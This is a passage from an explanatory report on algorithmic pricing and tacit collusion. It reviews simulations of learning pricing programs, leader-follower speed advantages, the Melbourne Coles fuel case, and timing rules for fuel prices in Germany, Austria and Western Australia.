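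To detect punishment, the researchers let each pair of programs settle, forced one of them to cut its price to a random lower level, and recorded how both priced over their next 30 updates. They did the same with programs that had updated only once, whose reactions depended almost entirely on random starting values. They compared the price paths by dynamic time warping, which stretches and shifts paths in time before measuring how far apart they are, so a quick punishment and a slow one count as similar if they have the same shape. At $q=1$, the paths of two trained programs were about 13 units apart on average, compared with about 22 for a trained and an untrained program.

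Finally, a clustering algorithm grouped the paths without labels showing which ones came from trained programs. The score was 1 if the groups matched the true division exactly and about 0 if they matched it no better than chance. A high score shows that the trained programs had learned a common reaction, but not that the reaction made price cuts unprofitable. The researchers forced only price cuts, so they couldn't check whether a price rise would set off the same reaction. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that it did.

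When programs saw the current price, the collusion index remained very high even at $q=0$, and the clustering consistently detected punishment. When they saw averages, both measures depended heavily on $q$. At low values of $q$, Conjeaud and colleagues detected hardly any punishment, and the index was barely higher than for programs that price at random.

Averaged information combined with separate updates seems to prevent the programs from learning to collude, but they may not learn to compete either. If random pricing already gives an index of about 0.4, buyers may still pay well above the competitive price after punishment has disappeared.

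### The exploration objection

Some economists doubt that these simulations show collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) had programs learn to operate batteries in an electricity market. The programs quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin attributed to imperfect exploration instead of sophisticated strategy. They also studied the market of Calvano and colleagues, and *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) reports that collusion there disappeared when exploring programs tried the competitive price instead of a random one. A real shop's program could do this only if the competitive price were already known. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) adds that more sophisticated algorithms might increase competition.

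Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, argues that high prices and apparent punishment both arise because programs experiment simultaneously and their estimates are slow to change. On this view, the punishment doesn't keep prices high. If so, having the programs update at different times should lower prices even when the programs can see each other.

In the runs where programs saw the current price, separate updates left the index very high, which seems to contradict this. But those runs aren't a clean test, because Conjeaud and colleagues reduced both programs' exploration on the same schedule, from purely random choices at the start to almost none at the end. Even at $q=0$, the programs therefore did most of their experimenting during the same period and stopped at nearly the same time, unlike programs that shops adopt in different years.

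These programs also explored fairly little. In Calvano and colleagues' main setting, random choices alone would lead a program to visit each entry in its table about 20 times. Conjeaud and colleagues reduced exploration faster, which lowers the figure to about eight. After eight revisions at a learning rate of 0.1, an entry's arbitrary starting value still makes up 43% of the estimate. Programs visit the entries they rate highly far more often, but they may have learned very little about the alternatives.

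Some evidence also suggests that the programs learn something closer to real collusion. In the main setting of Calvano and colleagues, half the pairs had reached a Nash equilibrium, and the average program was giving up only 0.2% of its long-run payoff. When the researchers forced a small price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to where they had settled. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found much larger missed gains, so it is unclear how well the trained programs respond to each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept that programs sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible, and examine how the rate and kind of exploration separate such cases from genuine collusion.

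Part of the dispute is about how quickly algorithms learn to collude. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning takes too long to find collusive equilibria for them to matter to a firm. However, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that some more advanced algorithms learn to collude much faster in the same market. In some runs, they reached collusive prices at which each was responding optimally to the other. A timing rule designed around Q-learning's weaknesses might therefore not work on more advanced algorithms.

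If the objection is right, a timing rule could even do harm. High prices that persist because programs haven't tested the alternatives should fade as the programs test more prices. A platform that allows one price change a day instead of one a minute also allows only one experiment a day, so the correction would take 1,440 times as long. But more exploration doesn't always help. According to *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, memoryless programs return to competition faster when they try profitable price cuts, while trying unprofitable prices can delay that return.

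### What a platform could conclude

Conjeaud and colleagues suggest randomising update times, but Klein concluded nearly the opposite, that forcing firms to update simultaneously instead of taking turns would prevent collusion, as long as they couldn't use past prices. But programs that remember past prices can collude even when they update simultaneously, and spontaneous coupling occurs when programs without memory update simultaneously.

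The case against making programs act at the same time is therefore stronger than the case for making them act at different times. Simultaneous moves, like those under FuelWatch or in batch auctions, could lead programs with little information about each other to collude when they otherwise would not. Most online shops already change their prices at irregular times, for example when stock runs low, so extra randomness would make less difference there.

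Updating at different times would probably make the least difference to collusion where rivals' prices are easy to see. Klein cites a study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu of German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two competing stations had both done so, their margins rose by 28% on average. Germany had a public price-transparency scheme but did not require stations to change their prices simultaneously. The researchers couldn't observe how the software worked, but their result is consistent with the simulations in which programs see current prices and collude despite updating at different times.

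Hiding current prices from programs is difficult when buyers need to see them. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest publishing average prices and regulating scraping, the automated copying of prices from rivals' websites. But their simulations cover only one kind of average, which restarts each time a program updates. If a platform published daily averages to programs that update every hour, the programs would receive older information, averaged over a longer period, and nobody has tested how that would affect what they learn.

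The evidence is also narrow. Conjeaud and colleagues tested two firms that used simple tables of estimates, and each result for programs with memory rests on ten runs. In Calvano and colleagues' main setting, the index had a standard deviation of 0.11 between runs. With the same spread, an average of ten runs would have a standard error of about 0.035. That would be precise enough to establish the large gap between current and averaged prices, but not to estimate the effect of a modest change in $q$.

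Both programs also used the same settings, which real competitors might not choose. Carissimo and colleagues studied stateless Q-learners that repeatedly pick routes through a congested network. When all the learners learned from their own experience at the same fast rate, they cycled through patterns that were better for the group than the Nash equilibrium. But each designer could gain by choosing a slower rate, and when every designer chose in its own interest, almost all of the group's advantage disappeared. If pricing programs behave similarly, spontaneous coupling may be rare among independent firms even when their programs update together.

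The most important assumption for a timing rule is that chance alone determines when the programs update. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that $q$ could also represent how quickly a program detects a rival's new price and updates in response. But a program that changes its price because it has just scraped its rival's is moving second, with data on what the rival charged, rather than simultaneously.

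## What happens when one agent reacts faster than the others?

When one of two competing firms can respond to the other's price faster, both tend to charge more than the competitive price, even if they aren't colluding. The slower firm has less reason to cut its price because it knows the faster one will soon respond. The price increase is usually modest, but it can be large if the faster firm also commits to a pricing rule that punishes its rival for charging too little. Delays are more useful against this effect than against tacit collusion between patient firms, because they only need to be long compared with the time between the slower firm's price changes.

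### A leader and a follower

Suppose two firms have no costs, and the first firm's sales are

$$q_1=1-p_1+\tfrac{1}{2}p_2$$

The second firm's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. Each firm's most profitable price is then 1/2 plus a quarter of its rival's price. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge 0.667.

Now suppose the first firm sets its price every Sunday for the whole week, and the second firm sees that price and responds at once. If the first firm raises its price by 0.04, the second raises its own by 0.01, which sends some customers back, so the first firm loses 0.035 in sales instead of 0.04. The first firm's profit is $p_1(1.25-0.875\,p_1)$, which is highest at a price of 0.714. The second firm then charges 0.679.

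| | First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous pricing | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| First firm leads, second responds | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Full collusion | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Both firms earn more than under simultaneous pricing, but the fast one gains much more, because it can undercut a rival that has already raised its price. Neither firm punishes the other or gives up profit now to earn more later, yet the collusion index would still be about 0.16.

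A delay in the second firm's response weakens the effect. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the week that remains once the response takes effect. If sales arrive evenly through the week, the first firm charges

$$p_1=\frac{10}{15-\alpha}$$

With an instant response, $\alpha$ is 1 and the price is 0.714. A one-day delay lowers the price to 0.707, a delay of half a week lowers it to 0.690, and a full week brings it back to 0.667.

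### Five online retailers

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that online retailers differ in how quickly they change prices and that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion. They collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019, but did not identify the individual retailers in their results. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, early in the morning, and the other two changed them once a week, early on Sunday.

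The fast retailers seemed to monitor the slow ones' prices. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest changed their own prices for that product 13% and 34% more often over the next three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

These gaps fit the leader-and-follower model, but they are much larger than speed alone would explain. Brown and MacKay found that shipping costs weren't the main cause, then fitted a model in which the retailers could have different kinds of customers. In that model, one of the weekly retailers charges 32% more than the fastest retailer. If all five set their prices simultaneously, it would still charge more than the fastest retailer, by 36%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the weekly retailers' customers being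 less willing to switch.

The better measure of harm is how much speed differences raise prices overall. In the same model, average prices are 5.2% higher than under simultaneous pricing, profits are 9.6% higher, and consumers are 4.1% worse off. However, the model assumes that fast retailers respond before their slower rivals have sold much. In the data, the response to a Sunday price change took two or three days to appear, so the true effect may be smaller.

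### Why a firm might choose to be slow

If a slow firm bought the same technology as its rival, the two would set prices simultaneously again, and both would earn less. Brown and MacKay illustrate this with two firms whose customers switch more readily than in the example above. When both firms are slow, or both are fast, each earns a profit of 1. When one can update its price twice as often as the other, the slow firm earns 1.08 and the fast one 1.21.

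If both firms are slow, one would therefore pay up to 21% of its profit for faster software. If both are fast, one would pay up to 8% of its profit to become slower, even though its rival would gain more from the change. Each would prefer the other to be the slow one, so it isn't obvious which would slow down. In practice, old computer systems and the cost of replacing them may determine which firm is slower.

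Being slow works only if the firm can't easily change its price. In the worked example, once the second firm has chosen 0.679, the first firm would like to cut its price from 0.714 to about 0.670, but it can't until Sunday.

### How a fast firm can push up its rival's price

So far, the fast firm has chosen its best response to its rival's current price. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, show that it can earn much more by deciding its responses in advance. In their model the slower firm cares only about profit in the current period, so ordinary collusion is impossible.

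Two quantities describe the fast firm's technology. Its speed advantage, $\alpha$, is again the share of the slower firm's pricing period that remains after the fast firm responds. If the fast firm can update every 15 minutes and its rival every hour, $\alpha$ is 3/4. The fast firm's commitment is $\beta\gamma$, where $\beta$ is its discount factor and $\gamma$ is the probability that it can't rewrite its program in a given period. Commitment is close to 1 for a patient firm that almost never changes its program, even if the program changes prices every few minutes.

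In their main example the competitive price is 1 and the collusive price is 2. The table gives the fast firm's price first and its rival's second:

| | No commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| No speed advantage | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.14 and 1.05 |
| Instant response | 1.05 and 1.14 | 1.93 and 2.15 |

Either advantage alone raises prices by at most 14%, but the two together roughly double prices. The fast firm programs a target price of 1.93 for itself and 2.15 for its rival. If the rival charges anything other than 2.15, the program immediately switches to whatever price is then most profitable for the fast firm.

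If the fast firm's price were fixed at 1.93, the rival would cut its own price from 2.15 to 1.31 and earn 1.29. But the fast firm's program responds too quickly for that to work. The rival's best alternative to 2.15 is 1.14, and the program responds to that with 1.05. The rival then earns about 0.76, the same as it earns at 2.15, so it gains nothing by cutting its price.

The fast firm needs to commit to its program because it, too, is tempted to cut its price. When its rival charges 2.15, the fast firm earns 1.21 at its target price but could earn 1.44 by charging 1.38. If it could rewrite the program every period, it would make this cut, and a rival that expected it to do so would no longer charge 2.15.

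Consumers do worse than under full collusion only when speed and commitment are both close to their maximum. Colluding firms maximise their joint profit, but a coercive firm cares only about its own, so it pushes its rival's price even higher to drive customers to itself. With full commitment, the rival's price rises above the collusive level once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.8. At the extreme, the fast firm charges slightly less than it would under collusion, but the rival charges so much more that consumers are worse off overall. The firms' joint profit is also lower than under collusion. If the program instead matched its rival's price instantly, both firms would end up at the collusive price of 2.

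### A rival that doesn't know it is being coerced

This scheme seems to require a rival that understands the threat, so Brown and MacKay also tested a rival that looks only at its own prices and profits. It uses gradient learning, which means it compares its last two prices and the resulting profits, then moves its price in whichever direction seemed more profitable. When two such learners set prices simultaneously and adjust in small enough steps, they reach the competitive price.

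The fast firm now uses a simpler program that always charges a fixed fraction of its rival's price. When it can respond instantly, the best fraction is about 92%. If the rival cuts its price by 0.10, the fast firm cuts by about 0.09, and the rival's sales rise by only 0.029 instead of 0.075. To the rival, customers seem to hardly care about price, so it keeps raising its price until it reaches 1.73.

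In one simulation with $\alpha$ at 0.7, prices settled after about 20 periods, far sooner than with the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues. A platform therefore couldn't count on slow learning to protect buyers. But delaying the fast firm's response until halfway through each period would help. The rival would then settle at a price of 1.33 instead of 1.73.

The model may overstate the danger in markets with many sellers, or where slow sellers want to catch up. With ten slow rivals and the harsher program, prices are 18% above the competitive level rather than roughly double it. Under maximum coercion, the slow firm earns barely more than it would under competition (0.76 instead of 0.75), so it has a strong reason to buy faster software. Even so, a platform that takes a share of sellers' profits may have reason to allow unequal speeds.

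### A fuel retailer that lost sight of its rivals

An Australian competition case unintentionally left fuel retailers able to react to each other's prices at different speeds. Five large retailers in Melbourne shared prices through Informed Sources, a service that drivers couldn't see, which updated every station's price every 15 or 30 minutes. In 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission alleged that the service helped the retailers coordinate price increases. Coles, one of the five, left the service in April 2016 under a settlement. According to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), Coles agreed to stay off it and similar services for five years.

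The regulator expected more competition. But Informed Sources sent drivers around the city to record Coles's prices once a day, and soon covered about four fifths of Coles's stations. The other four retailers could still follow Coles closely, while Coles could no longer follow them in the same detail.

Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that competition weakened after the change. Coles's margin over the wholesale price rose by an average of 5.9 Australian cents a litre and its rivals' margins rose by 3.4 cents, increases of around 50%. Melbourne's fuel prices follow Edgeworth cycles, and Coles became much slower to cut its price after each peak. The average number of cuts its stations made in the first tenth of a cycle fell from 1.7 to 0.5. Its rivals cut their prices as often as before, but by smaller amounts.

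Byrne and colleagues estimate that Coles's daily profit rose 4%, while its rivals' profits rose between 38% and 77%. As in the worked example, the slow firm raised its price more and the fast firms gained more profit. The profit figures are less certain than the margins because they rely partly on a survey of fewer than 200 Melbourne consumers in each year. In that survey, the share who usually bought from Coles fell from 44% to 30%.

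The main comparison is of the same market before and after Coles left the service. Sydney couldn't serve as a control, because Coles left nationwide and prices there changed similarly. Coles's pricing also shifted in March, a month before its contract ended, perhaps because it had already lost access to the data. But no other major change in the market coincided with the shift, and the new pattern lasted until ownership changes in 2019.

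The case is good evidence that unequal information raised margins, but not that it did so without collusion. Byrne and colleagues show that some models of collusion also predict higher prices for everyone, with the largest increase at Coles. The retailers were already coordinating their large price increases before Coles left, so collusion plausibly explains part of the rise in margins.

### Learning slowly on purpose

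A firm can also slow its program down without changing how often it sets prices. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two programs that always reach the competitive price in the end. Each program charges either a high or a low price and gradually changes the probability of choosing the high one, in whichever direction raises its current profit. Before the programs start, each firm chooses a learning rate, which sets how quickly that probability changes. The firms care about all the profit they earn along the way, but discount later profit.

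In their example, each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other earns −3. Each firm earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does, so one might expect both to want programs that learn this as fast as possible.

But the benefit of switching to the low price depends on the rival. A firm gains 1 by undercutting a high-priced rival, and 2 by matching a low-priced one. As the first program moves towards the low price, the second therefore has more reason to move there too, and it learns faster. If $x$ and $y$ are the two programs' probabilities of charging the high price, the first falls at a rate of

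$$\frac{\gamma_1}{2}(2-y)$$

where $\gamma_1$ is the first firm's learning rate. When $y$ is 0.9, this is $0.55\,\gamma_1$. When $y$ reaches zero, it is $\gamma_1$, nearly twice as fast. A firm that learns too quickly therefore shortens the period in which its rival still charges a high price.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues started both programs at a probability of 0.9 and set the discount rate to 1. When the rival's learning rate was 1, the first firm did best with a rate of about 0.908. The rival would then want to slow down too, and each firm's rate is the best response to the other's when both are about 0.479. At that rate, the programs take about 2.5 units of time to reach the low price, compared with 1.2 when both rates are 1.

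Economists call the firms' choices strategic complements in this case, because one firm's low price makes a low price more attractive to the other. The choices are strategic substitutes if a rival's low price makes a low price less attractive. Both terms describe the firms' choices, not their products, which are identical to buyers in this model. If the gain from undercutting a high-priced rival were 3 instead of 1, for example, the choices would be strategic substitutes. Learning faster would then slow the rival's decline, and each firm would want the highest learning rate available.

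The proof covers a very simple market, and its timescale is hard to take literally. Only the ratio of the learning rate to the discount rate matters, so with a discount rate of 10% a year, the 2.5 units of time would be 25 years. Firms would probably change their programs long before then. Still, the result shows that a regulator can't assume an algorithm is harmless just because it eventually learns to compete.

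A timing rule would do little about slow learning. The learning rate determines how much a program adjusts with each update, so two programs that update at the same moments can still both learn slowly. A limit on how often prices may change could even lengthen the period of high prices.

### What equal speed would fix

Putting all firms on the same schedule removes the advantage of responding second, so the fast firm can no longer use it to coerce a short-sighted rival. But the schedule has to be at least as slow as the slowest firm's. If a platform allowed one price change a day, a retailer whose software updated only on Sundays would still be a leader for most of the week. Making the slow firm faster would also work, but that firm may prefer to stay slow.

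Delaying every firm equally can be enough if the slow firm is slow only because it takes longer to notice price changes. Suppose one firm responds after 15 minutes and the other after an hour. If the platform holds every new price for a day and keeps it hidden until then, the responses take 24 hours 15 minutes and 25 hours, so the speed advantage $\alpha$ falls from 75% to 3%. If the slow firm instead updates its price only once a week, the same delay still leaves its rival six sevenths of the week to exploit. A platform could instead delay only the fast firms, much as some exchanges delay only certain orders.

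Two equally fast firms may still charge more than the competitive price if their pricing programs respond to each other almost instantly. Brown and MacKay give an example in which the competitive price is 1 and the collusive price is 1.5. Each firm commits to charging 1 plus a third of its rival's price. Both then charge 1.5, and neither can gain by choosing a different price or program. The programs don't use past prices or contain any obvious punishment. Many other prices are possible in this model, so it doesn't show that firms would reach the collusive one. To prevent collusive prices, Brown and MacKay suggest barring programs from using rivals' prices while still letting them change prices often in response to demand.

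Equal speed does not prevent tacit collusion either. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes research on Melbourne retailers that used Informed Sources to coordinate and whose margins rose about 30% over seven years. Restoring Coles's fast access might have reversed the increase that followed its departure, but it would also have brought back the conditions that had worried the regulator.

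Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024), in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, suggest a different remedy, which is to keep two large retailers from readily seeing each other's prices. If every retailer can see the others' prices quickly, one can raise its price knowing that the rest will soon notice and follow. Removing only one retailer's access doesn't stop this, because that retailer can raise its price first while the others watch. With the remedy in place, neither large retailer can count on the other to follow quickly. The model predicts that coordinated increases then fail if a retailer loses enough sales by raising its price first.

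## What happened when fuel stations were told when they could raise prices?

After Germany allowed fuel stations to raise prices only at noon, petrol margins rose by about 5 or 6 cents a litre. The estimates cover a short period in the middle of an oil shock, so they can't show whether the rule caused the increase. Older rules in Austria and Western Australia made prices steadier, but it is doubtful that they lowered them for long. The German and Austrian rules are also an odd way to prevent collusion, because a station can still match a rival's price cut immediately and has to wait only to raise its price again.

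### Why fuel is the closest field test

Fuel retail is the closest thing to a field test of timing rules for pricing software. The law sets the same timing for every station in the country, and since 2013 German stations have had to report each price change to a public transparency office almost immediately. There is good evidence that many German stations use pricing software.

Much of that evidence comes from a study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), which covers the period around 2017, when such software became widely available in Germany. They had no list of users, so they looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly, such as those that began to change prices more often or respond to rivals faster. A station might adopt software for reasons that also affect its margin. To reduce this problem, they used adoption across each station's brand, which mostly reflects decisions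 at headquarters. Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software but didn't change if only one did. Software that merely predicted demand better should have raised margins at isolated stations too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition.

Prices have come to change more often since then. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, report that Edgeworth cycles had increased from one a day to seven or eight, and that stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day before the reform. Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2026), in *Ölpreisschock und Kraftstoffpreise*, say that automated pricing is now the usual practice.

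### Germany's noon rule

The rule began as a response to confusing prices, not to collusion. A resolution by the Bundesrat (2025), the chamber that represents Germany's states, backed the Federal Cartel Office's concern that frequent changes were making fuel prices harder to follow. War in Iran then pushed petrol to about €2.20 a litre by mid-March 2026. The economics ministry proposed the noon rule on 11 March, and it took effect on 1 April.

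*High Noon* (Gregor, 2026) compared that day with the one before. The average station changed its petrol price between six and seven times instead of 20. Between noon and 3 p.m. petrol cost €2.22 on average, 6 cents more than at the same time on 31 March, and the price then fell more slowly than usual. By late evening petrol was 2 cents cheaper than the day before. Prices were 4 or 5 cents higher between midnight and 6 a.m., when no station could legally raise them, so many stations had probably raised them just before the law took effect.

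Jung and colleagues followed about 15,000 stations from 18 March to 15 April. They defined the margin as the pump price without taxes, minus a three-day average of the wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp region. They then compared margins with the trend from before 1 April, extended forward, and adjusted for weekdays and holidays. Petrol margins jumped 5.7 to 6.4 cents a litre above this trend, depending on which adjustments they included. With value-added tax, a 5.7-cent rise in the margin adds nearly 7 cents to the pump price, or about €3.40 for a 50-litre tank.

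The rule did make prices more predictable. They now peak once a day, at noon, instead of seven or eight times, and the cheapest time to buy is between about 7 a.m. and noon. Even then, drivers may not be paying less than before. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule's effect on petrol margins was about 5 cents smaller at 7 a.m. than at midnight. Since the average increase was nearly 6 cents, the early-morning margin would be roughly the same as before the reform. Gregor's figures for the first day fit this, since prices between 6 a.m. and noon were the same as the day before.

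### How much of the increase was due to the rule?

The rule applied to every German station at once, so Jung and colleagues had no control group. They had to assume that petrol margins would otherwise have continued on their previous path, which is a strong assumption five weeks into an oil shock. Easter also fell in the first week, when the effect peaked at about 8 cents before settling slightly below 6.

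It is unclear whether the increase kept shrinking. The estimated trend after 1 April would have eliminated it in five to eight weeks, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that there was any decline.

A subtler problem is that the margin, measured against a wholesale price in the Netherlands and Belgium, includes what German refineries and wholesalers add as well as what stations keep. Haucap (2026), in *Stellungnahme für die Anhörung im Ausschuss für Wirtschaft und Energie*, told the German parliament before the reform that wholesale margins had already widened since the war began. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, German refinery margins had risen by 5 to 6 cents relative to the same benchmark, about as much as the increase that followed the noon rule. Haucap also co-wrote the margin study.

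Fuel prices also tend to follow oil prices up quickly and down slowly, as Breiderhoff and Dewenter point out. If wholesale prices fell in early April, margins would therefore have widened for a while even without the rule.

However, these explanations don't fit the timing well. In the two weeks before the reform, petrol margins had moved by only about 2 cents in either direction, then jumped on the day it took effect. A gradual change at the refineries would not cause a sudden jump. The rule probably raised petrol margins in its first two weeks, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

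Jung and colleagues found no significant effect for diesel, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. With all controls, they estimate an increase of 2.3 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.6 to 7.3, which easily includes the increase they found for petrol. Diesel margins had swung by as much as 15 cents before the reform because the war had made diesel scarce worldwide.

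*Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* used a different statistical model and reached similar results, with an increase of nearly 5 cents for petrol and no discernible effect on diesel. It measured retail prices instead of margins. If those prices include tax, the increase is about 4 cents before tax, somewhat below the estimate by Jung and colleagues but well within its margin of error. The agreement suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but it is weaker evidence that the policy caused the increase, because any other shock that hit petrol in early April could affect both estimates.

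The federal government also concluded in its first evaluation that fuel had probably not become cheaper, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. It counted six to seven price changes a day and described prices as steadier. The ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, complains that the rule has made price swings within the day even larger, according to Rhein-Zeitung. Prices can be steadier and still swing more within the day because one large rise has replaced many small ones.

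Studying a longer period will be hard because the government keeps changing fuel policy. Four weeks after the rule began, it cut fuel duty by 16.7 cents a litre for two months. If stations passed on only 90% of that cut, petrol would cost 1.7 cents a litre more than if they passed on all of it, and a careless researcher could mistake the difference for an effect of the noon rule. Autohaus' *Spritpreisdeckel für Verdi zu spät* reports that in September the government was planning another tax cut to last until December. The price cap follows in January. The law requires an evaluation after one year, and by then all of these measures will have overlapped with the noon rule.

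### Breaches, and the campaign to abolish the rule

Many stations have raised prices at forbidden times. In Saxony-Anhalt, the authorities had recorded about 10,000 deviations by mid-July, and 151 of the state's 450 stations were involved in April alone, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen in Sachsen-Anhalt massenhaft verletzt* (2026). The total averages about one deviation per station every five days. Some may be reporting errors, and a station that raises the prices of several fuels at once may be counted more than once.

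*Viele Tankstellen scheren sich nicht um 12-Uhr-Regel* reports thousands of breaches of the noon rule in Berlin, where the authorities have opened proceedings. Late price rises are easy to detect because stations report their own prices, but punishment is slower. The Cartel Office collects the data while state and local authorities handle the cases, and SWP's *Wer sanktioniert Spritpreis-Sünder?* describes a backlog between them.

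Because stations sometimes broke the rule, Jung and colleagues' margin estimates measure its effect with partial compliance. Full compliance might have had a larger or different effect.

By September 2026 the rule had few supporters. The ADAC wanted to abolish it, and *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reports that the state of Schleswig-Holstein had raised the issue in the Bundesrat, which can't repeal a federal law on its own. The rule was still in force when that debate began, but it is unclear whether it has changed since.

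The independent stations' opposition is more surprising. *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026) reports that just over two thirds favoured complete abolition in a survey by their trade association. Yet Jung and colleagues found that margins rose most at stations belonging to small brands or none, by about 0.8 cents more than at the large chains. If these stations were keeping an extra 6 or 7 cents a litre, they would probably like the rule. Perhaps the increase didn't last, or refineries and wholesalers took part of it. The stations may also have lost customers or dislike having to set a price for the whole day.

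### Austria's two rules

In 2009, Austria began limiting price rises to once a day, at midnight, and in 2011 it moved the permitted time to noon. As in Germany, stations may cut prices at any time.

Breiderhoff and Dewenter's summary of the research reports that prices became steadier under the Austrian rule, but studies disagree about whether and when they fell. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021) compared Austria with a weighted combination of other countries and found that the 2009 version lowered prices, especially for petrol, though the effect faded. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025) found no significant effect in 2009 but a reduction after the 2011 revision.

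One reason is that Austria introduced another measure at around the same time. Its official price-comparison site lists the ten stations nearest to a driver but gives prices only for the cheapest five. A station that charges too much drops out of the price comparison, so it has a reason to cut its price. Rivals also learn less about each other from the site, which Breiderhoff and Dewenter argue makes coordination harder. Private websites and apps have since published fuller information, so the effect may be weaker now.

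This display rule could account for some or all of the price reduction that researchers have attributed to the timing rule. Haucap cites Martin (2024), which found that such a display intensifies competition, and urged the German parliament to adopt it as well. Germany copied only the timing rule and still publishes every station's price. If the display rule caused most of the price reduction in Austria, German drivers had little reason to expect lower prices.

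In theory, restricting when stations adjust their prices can also soften competition and raise prices. Obradovits (2014) showed this in a model of the Austrian market, according to Siemroth (2026) in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*. In March 2026 Austria was planning to go further and allow price rises only three times a week. Haucap warned that this could backfire, because coordination tends to get easier as prices change less often. Stations would also charge extra to protect themselves against wholesale prices rising before they could next raise their own.

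### How stations in Perth learned to coordinate

Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme is stricter. Stations submit the next day's price without knowing what their rivals will submit, and may neither raise nor cut it for 24 hours. This is close to the simultaneous pricing in most simulations.

According to Breiderhoff and Dewenter's summary, Wang (2009) found that prices fell at first because the rule disrupted coordination between the stations. The stations then adapted and coordinated again. The rule made prices steadier but had little other lasting effect.

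Byrne and de Roos (2019) used 15 years of prices from every station in Perth, the state capital, to trace how coordination developed further. From about 2010, BP, the largest retailer, signalled a simple pattern to rivals by raising its prices on Thursdays and then cutting them by about 2 Australian cents a day. Over roughly three years the other large retailers adopted the same pattern, and margins rose. A fixed weekday and a round number are focal points, choices that stand out enough for firms to settle on them without discussion. Because FuelWatch published everyone's prices each day, BP could see who had followed.

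The simple theory of reaction lags would predict this result, since a one-day delay is far too short to stop patient firms from colluding. The delay did make leading a price increase more expensive, because a station that raised its price alone had to keep it high all day, but BP evidently thought leading was worth the expense.

| | Western Australia, since 2001 | Austria, since 2011 | Germany, since April 2026 |
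|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises | Once a day, all stations together | Once a day, at noon | Once a day, at noon |
| Price cuts | Only at the same moment as rises | Any time | Any time |
| Official price information | Every station | Cheapest five of the nearest ten | Every station |
| Average prices | Fell at first, then coordination returned | Studies disagree | Petrol margins up about 5 or 6 cents at first |

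### Why a limit on price rises might raise prices

Under the German rule, a station that cuts its price cannot raise it again until the next noon. Suppose two neighbouring stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre. At 2 p.m. one of them cuts its price by a cent and takes all its rival's customers for 15 minutes, until the rival matches the cut. In those 15 minutes, it earns €2 more than it would have without the cut. After that, each station earns €1 an hour less than before until prices go back up.

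With eight price cycles a day, the next increase is never more than about three hours away. The later loss is at most €2.75 and usually less than €2, so the cut tends to be profitable. Under the noon rule, the next increase is 22 hours away and the loss is nearly €22. The cut is profitable only if the station makes it less than two and a quarter hours before noon. Stations sell little fuel at night, so the real loss would be smaller, but the example shows why prices might fall slowly after noon and be lowest the next morning.

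Under tacit collusion, stations can punish undercutting as quickly as before, and the rule makes the punishment last longer. A delay meant to weaken collusion should do nearly the opposite. Haucap made the related point before the reform that a station has less reason to cut its price in the afternoon if doing so ruins its margin for the night. This reluctance doesn't require collusion, since it would also affect a station that ignored the past.

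Raising the price, by contrast, has become safer. Going up first is costly in an ordinary Edgeworth cycle, but the law now makes all stations wait until noon to raise their prices. A station that goes up at noon and finds that its rivals haven't can cut its price a few minutes later, while a station that stays low has to wait a whole day for another chance. Each station therefore has good reason to start high, whatever it expects the others to do. This could explain why margins jumped immediately, before stations had time to learn a new way of coordinating.

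Gregor suggests that the rule may make tacit coordination easier. The early data can't distinguish this from individual stations' reluctance to cut prices, since either would produce a high price at noon and a slow decline. Stations are clearly still competing, because the average station cuts its price five or six times a day.

The choice of noon might matter too. Siemroth modelled two stations whose customers are partly price-sensitive and partly captive. In any hour, the price is

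$$p=c+\frac{\tau}{\lambda}$$

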